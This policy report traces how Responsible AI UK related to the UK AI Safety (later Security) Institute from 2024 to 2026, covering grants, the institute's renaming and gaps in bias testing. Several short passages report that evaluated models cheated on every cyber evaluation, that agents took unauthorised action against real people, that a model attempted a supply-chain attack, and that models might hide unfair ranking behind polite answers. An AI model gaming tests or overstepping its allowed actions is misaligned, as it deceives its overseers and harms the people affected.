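One of RAi UK's smaller projects is explicitly about AI safety, and covers AI in ships, aircraft and communications. Jennifer Williams of the University of Southampton leads it, with partners at George Washington University and the Australian National University. In *AI Regulation Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Williams wrote that "Responsible research innovation is the foundation of AI safety" because safety extends from a system's first design to the people who use it.

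Williams's main example is shipping. International rules already govern how vessels operate at sea, and they will still apply when a vessel has no crew. Her team therefore compares what people achieve alone with what people and AI achieve together, and looks for places where the rules no longer fit. This is similar in form to AISI's uplift studies, which compare people with and without AI to find out whether a model makes an attacker more capable. Williams instead wants to know whether a ship's operators can still meet the rules.

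Williams also found that academics who develop maritime technology are often unaware of how others may later use their research. That is a good reason to involve users and regulators early, but it doesn't establish that responsible research is the foundation of the whole field. AISI could measure o1's hacking ability without determining how o1's designers had consulted the public. Her claim is more convincing for a system with a known purpose and known rules, such as a ship, than for a general-purpose model.

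Other researchers funded by RAi UK also present their work as safety research. In *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*, Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues argue that safe AI needs audits in which ordinary people take part. AISI and RAi UK both use the word "safety", but that is not evidence that the two bodies worked together.

### Ramchurn and the International AI Safety Report

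Better evidence comes from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and 30 countries, the EU and the UN took part. AISI provided the secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the full report in January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris.

Gopal Ramchurn, RAi UK's chief executive, was a senior adviser to the January 2025 edition, with a "core focus on AI Sustainability", according to RAi UK. It adds that other researchers from the programme were among the 100 or so experts involved, but does not name them. Ramchurn was therefore contributing to a project that AISI helped to run, but his subject had been a theme of RAi UK's own town halls and was not among the areas in which AISI tested models. He could also advise on sustainability without accepting the case for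 catastrophic risk or giving up his view that AI would not threaten humanity.

RAi UK's other contacts with the state in this period mostly did not involve AISI. According to RAi UK's first annual report, Wendy Hall and Muffy Calder gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into foundation models and large language models. Ramchurn and Calder also gave evidence to a Lords committee on AI in weapons, which then made Calder its special adviser. RAi UK responded to a consultation by DSIT, AISI's parent department, on a tool for managing AI. But Calder's working group on defence, security and the courts was still considering how to put its research problems to DSIT and two other departments, which would be a little surprising if RAi UK had already been working closely with AISI.

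### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

In May 2024 AISI announced a grant programme that brought it closer to RAi UK's area of work. AISI acknowledged in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) that it had until then concentrated on how models themselves could cause harm, whereas the risks also depend on "the systems and infrastructure in which they operate". RAi UK had made much the same point when it asked applicants to go beyond testing individual algorithms. The programme was meant to address this gap, and AISI named UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute as its partners, but not RAi UK.

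UKRI and UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a guide for applicants, distinguishes model safety (making the model less dangerous) from systemic safety (protecting the society that uses it). If a model can help with cyberattacks, for example, work on systemic safety might make the electricity grid harder to attack. The grants would fund "sociotechnical research", and the guide listed education, the media, law and health among the sectors of interest. PHAWM and AdSoLve were already working on health, and between them they also covered media content and law. However, AISI wanted research on how frontier AI might expose weaknesses over the following two to five years, while RAi UK's projects also covered older and simpler systems, such as NHS Scotland's predictor.

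The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, both parts of UKRI, ran the assessment of more than 300 applications. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel judged those, and AISI made the final choice of 20. Each award was worth up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million, not much more than RAi UK had given PHAWM alone.

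UKRI's part in this is a weak link between the two bodies, because running a competition for AISI did not give RAi UK any say in the result. The names of the winners, which AISI published after its change of name in February 2025, are more informative. At least three of the 20 awards went to members of RAi UK's leadership team:

| Award holder | Position in RAi UK | Project that AISI funded |
|---|---|---|
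| Gina Neff | Deputy chief executive | What workplaces need in order to counter systemic risks from AI |
| Caitlin Bentley, with two partners from industry | Deputy chair for skills | Training people to work safely with AI that controls physical machines |
| Shoaib Ehsan and Jack Stilgoe, with Michael Milford | Deputy chairs for equities and for ecosystem coordination | Whether AI can work out where someone took a photograph, and the risk to privacy |

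Another winner, at the University of Edinburgh, has a project on investment strategies with the acronym AEGIS. It is unrelated to the RAi UK project of the same name, which is about machines that imitate empathy.

AISI funded research by four of RAi UK's leaders. It chose their projects in an open competition, however, and listed the four under their universities. The funding is good evidence that AISI valued their work, but it does little to show that the two organisations had an agreement.

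AISI funded Neff to study AI in the workplace after she had criticised the Bletchley summit for neglecting skills and work.

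## From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, February 2025 to December 2026

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) set out his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. AISI would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". In AISI's founding paper, the government had planned to draw on RAi UK's work on bias, among other subjects.

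### Kyle's reasons for the new name

Kyle argued that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that Britain could not enjoy AI's benefits without dealing with its dangers. He also said the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but cited no survey. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and AISI would test models from any country, whether or not their makers released them for download.

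Two other programmes in Kyle's department would deal with bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports sociotechnical ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and DSIT's work on AI assurance is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. Kyle did not mention RAi UK, although UKRI was funding it to study the same problems. He may have left it out because he was listing DSIT's own initiatives.

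Some observers suspected a political motive. That week the UK, like the United States, had declined to sign the declaration at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. In the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) saw AISI's new mission as part of a strategy of staying aligned with President Trump. The timing is consistent with this view, and Kyle's talk of unleashing AI resembled what the American vice-president had just said in Paris, but neither shows why Kyle made the decision.

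### How much of AISI's work changed

Kyle insisted that AISI's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ian Hogarth, still AISI's chair, said the institute had focused on security from the start. Neither claim fits AISI's original remit. In 2023 Rishi Sunak had said AISI would explore "all the risks", from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, and AISI had later invited grant applications on social harms.

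Hogarth was closer to the truth about where AISI put its effort. By October 2024 AISI was already describing its work on societal impacts without mentioning bias, so Kyle's decision probably stopped very little research on it. But the decision ended a public commitment that AISI's critics could have held the government to.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent AI research body, objected on those grounds. He told The Independent that the government risked failing to address a range of harms it had promised to tackle through AISI, and that it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them. He also warned that more scandals like those in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, where biased systems had already caused harm, could turn the public against AI. The two programmes named in Kyle's letter partly answer this objection, but Kyle did not say whether either would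 examine the frontier models that AISI was testing.

Meyer went further than Birtwistle and wrote that AISI had stopped watching societal risks and no longer seemed to be focusing on the danger of AI escaping human control. Both judgements turned out to be wrong. Kyle ended his letter by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model can copy itself without help. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, a funding programme in which AISI was a partner, had raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects on making AI systems behave as intended.

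Much of AISI's published work in 2026 was about cybersecurity. That spring, it reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could finish on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. In July, it said it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. During another routine test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves planting malicious code in software that other people rely on.

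AISI also continued to study how AI affects society. It investigated whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and in December 2025 it published a large study in the journal Science of how chatbots persuade people. It ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI speeds up common office tasks. In another paper, its researchers found that the way users phrase a question affects how far a model flatters or simply agrees with them. On 5 May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and "societal resilience", its term for helping society withstand the spread of AI.

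RealityTest, a benchmark AISI released on 8 June 2026, shows how close this work can come to RAi UK's. It tests whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks. AISI based the questions on how real users probe a system's identity, and covered five languages in both text and speech. If a model reliably disclosed this in English but did not in another language, speakers of that language would be easier to deceive. Many researchers at RAi UK would call that a fairness problem, and RealityTest could detect it even though bias is no longer one of AISI's subjects.

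The renaming therefore changed AISI's work less than its critics feared, but more than Kyle admitted. The AI Security Institute still lists human influence and societal resilience among its research areas, alongside cyber misuse, safeguards and human control of AI, but it does not list bias.

### RAi UK's evidence to Parliament

RAi UK does not seem to have responded to the renaming at the time. Its next blog post, on 20 February 2025, was about how to choose a training course, and the blog had no posts about AISI's new name that year. Individual leaders may have commented elsewhere, as several had on the Bletchley summit.

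RAi UK did criticise AISI's remit seven months later. In July 2025 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for evidence on how the UK should regulate AI. Eight researchers, including Kiden, Yazdanpanah and Gopal Ramchurn, replied on behalf of RAi UK and a related project at Southampton. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, they called continued support for AISI "a step in the right direction", but objected that it concentrated on misuse and on attempts to get round safeguards, which left out bias, fairness and the protection of vulnerable groups. They added that a government or business could violate people's rights, sometimes unintentionally, even with a tool that was itself safe.

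Their best example was a government plan to estimate the age of asylum seekers from photographs of their faces. An asylum seeker who says he is 16 may have no documents to prove it, and officials must decide whether to treat him as a child. The software learns from millions of images how faces usually change with age. But violence, malnutrition and trauma can make a child look older, so the system may be most likely to mistake the children who have suffered most for adults. This could happen without anyone hacking or misusing the system. A test of its average accuracy might miss the problem unless it included enough children with such histories.

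Kiden and colleagues mostly criticised the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth through AI, rather than AISI. They wanted the plan to explain how people would consent to the use of their data and appeal against automated decisions. They also regretted that it did not propose an outside body to oversee human rights. On liability, they argued that responsibility can shift between developers, owners and users. For instance, if harm follows a software update, the developer may seem responsible, but a user's settings may be the cause.

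Sarah Kiden, the lead author, gave oral evidence to the committee on 29 October 2025. The written submission identified the gap in testing frontier models for bias, but did not ask the government to return bias to AISI's remit, offer RAi UK's researchers as a substitute, or propose anyone else to do the testing.

### Who tests frontier models for bias?

AISI would be the obvious candidate to test models for bias before release, because companies give it models before the public can use them. In September 2025, AISI wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had also shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a research agreement that covers access to its proprietary models and data. Kyle did not describe any such access for the two programmes to which he assigned work on bias. Unless AISI looks for bias anyway, testing for it before release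 is left to the companies, an arrangement that Hogarth had opposed in 2023.

RAi UK's researchers can still do a lot of research on a model once it is public. To find out whether it favours job applicants with certain names, for example, they can send it CVs that differ only in the name and compare its recommendations. If the model recommends 50% of one group for interview and 45% of the other, a test with about 1,600 CVs in each group has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment is cheap and uses the same version of the model that employers will use, so special access matters less here than in AISI's work on weapons.

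Early access would still help, because a company can correct a bias more easily before hospitals and employers have built products on the model. Testers with inside knowledge of the safeguards could also tell whether a model has only learned to answer direct questions about race or sex politely, while still ranking candidates unfairly. Researchers can study downloadable models more closely, and AISI found in 2026 that two leading ones matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But tests of a downloadable model reveal little about bias in another company's closed model.

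AISI could solve this by taking in a few of RAi UK's researchers around the time of a release. Kyle's wording does not rule this out, since a body can examine bias without making it a focus. But the companies would probably have to agree, because they give AISI access voluntarily.

Their agreement became less certain in September 2026. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September, although it gave access to comparable American organisations. Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision, and British officials feared that other American companies would follow. In April, AISI had tested an earlier Mythos model and found it to be the first to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If a company can withhold that model's successor,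 AISI's access is weaker than its record suggests.

On 11 September RAi UK published "Anthropic's AISI refusal heralds the end of the road for mutual collaboration", a blog post written mainly by Aled Lloyd Owen, with contributions from Ramchurn, Gina Neff and Wendy Hall. RAi UK's leaders were evidently following AISI's access to models closely, though they had none of their own. The headline's prediction looks premature, because in November AISI still counted pre-release access to leading models among its resources.

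### RAi UK's grants and its turn to infrastructure

Meanwhile, RAi UK was moving towards shorter projects and practical uses of AI. In January 2026 it awarded 11 collaboration grants of about £18,000 each, close to £200,000 in total. AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants had offered up to £200,000 for a single project. RAi UK's *RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants to support the UK’s Mission* (2026) lists four priorities: sustainability, skills, engineering, and the costs and benefits of using AI.

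With one of these grants, Sascha Ott of the University of Warwick is working with two NHS trusts to find out whether software that listens to consultations and writes the notes saves staff time. Miriam Fernandez of the Open University is studying whether AI widens the gender pay gap. At Manchester, Allysa Czerwinsky's team is examining extremist images and the AI tools meant to detect them, a subject close to the work of AISI's criminal misuse team. Another Warwick project, on frameworks for governing AI at national level, has Singapore's AI Safety Institute as a partner, but RAi UK did not name AISI as a partner in any of the 11 projects.

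Frontier models change faster than long academic projects can follow, and small grants partly solve this problem. Ulster University lists a project under RAi UK's main grant that was due to last only from January to March 2026. But £18,000 pays for at most a few months of one researcher's time. A project of that size could test a public model for a particular bias, but it could hardly monitor every new release.

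In its second annual report, RAi UK promised to seek greater impact in the present "while anticipating future threats and challenges". It said its annual meeting would focus on the responsible use of AI in critical national infrastructure. Its plans for 2026 also included work with the police, the defence sector and measurement specialists on better ways to evaluate AI. Kyle's letter also refers to critical infrastructure, and AISI had cited the electricity grid in its guidance on systemic safety. RAi UK's interests now overlapped more with AISI's, though it continued to describe its goal as responsible adoption.

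### The Ambassadors Council, Delhi and Edinburgh

RAi UK's most direct plan for contact with bodies like AISI came from its International Ambassadors Council, a group of researchers, officials and business people from several countries. Hall chairs it and Sana Khareghani is her deputy. At the first meetings, in October 2025, participants discussed an international network, led by RAi UK, that would connect "global institutions and AI Safety Institutes". They also wanted joint testing and open data. When Responsible AI UK (2025) launched the council publicly on 8 December, its announcement covered shared principles, advice to governments and better links between research and policy, but did not mention safety institutes.

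The council was to continue its planning in Delhi in February 2026, around the time of India's AI Impact Summit. It met on 21 February at the University of Southampton's campus there for Responsible AI UK's *Workshop on International Perspectives on Responsible AI*, an invitation-only event of three and a half hours. The advertised speakers were Hall, Ramchurn and four members of the council, including Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, and Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, a Canadian research institute. None of the speakers represented AISI. RAi UK later posted a video of Ramchurn's reflections on the trip. There is no public sign that the workshop led to an agreement with any safety institute.

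The UK AI Research Symposium (UKAIRS) in Edinburgh, on 24 and 25 November 2026, offered an easier opportunity. RAi UK helped to organise it, according to APRIL's *UKAIRS 2026*, and the symposium brought together much of the UK's publicly funded AI research. UKAIRS listed panellists from the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Academy of Engineering, but none from AISI. No presenter gave AISI as an affiliation in the 186 entries in UKAIRS's *Poster Sessions*. AISI staff could still have attended without speaking.

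The programme included work relevant to AISI, so a lack of common subjects does not explain AISI's absence from it. Shaun Feakins of the University of York presented a poster on safety cases for frontier AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI has studied the same method since 2024. A poster from Queen Mary University of London described a platform for evaluating AI systems against their users' requirements, and one from Oxford proposed a way to test language models against human rights standards.

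### No public agreement with AISI

In May 2024, UKRI wrote in *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* that RAi UK was developing research to support the work of "major initiatives such as the AI Safety Institute". This goes further than the mention of RAi UK in AISI's founding paper, but the announcement names no project, budget or contact at AISI.

There is no public evidence that an agreement, a secondment or a joint project followed. AISI's list of publications and announcements up to October 2026 includes no item about RAi UK. RAi UK's *Our Events*, which goes back to its first town hall in June 2023, lists a conversation with Google DeepMind but no event billed as held with AISI. Some contact may have gone unannounced, since RAi UK says it has engaged with 35 government agencies but does not name them all.

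Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) and AISI have not announced a formal agreement with each other. They probably would have if one existed, because both publicise their partnerships. In May 2026 AISI signed a memorandum with Australia's AI Safety Institute that, according to the UK government, allows for staff exchanges. It has also announced work with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and the voice technology company ElevenLabs. RAi UK has a formal partnership with the Partnership on AI, an international group of more than 120 organisations, and has joined the European Trustworthy AI Association, which large industrial companies founded.

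Money may limit what they can still arrange. AISI has £66 million a year, nearly twice RAi UK's entire grant, and the government has committed to funding it long term. RAi UK's grant is due to end on 31 March 2028, under the terms of the call the University of Cambridge advertised. UKRI plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030. SME Web's *UK Research and Innovation outlines strategy for £1.6 billion in AI sector* lists responsible and trustworthy AI among the strategy's six priorities, so there may be money for a successor to RAi UK.
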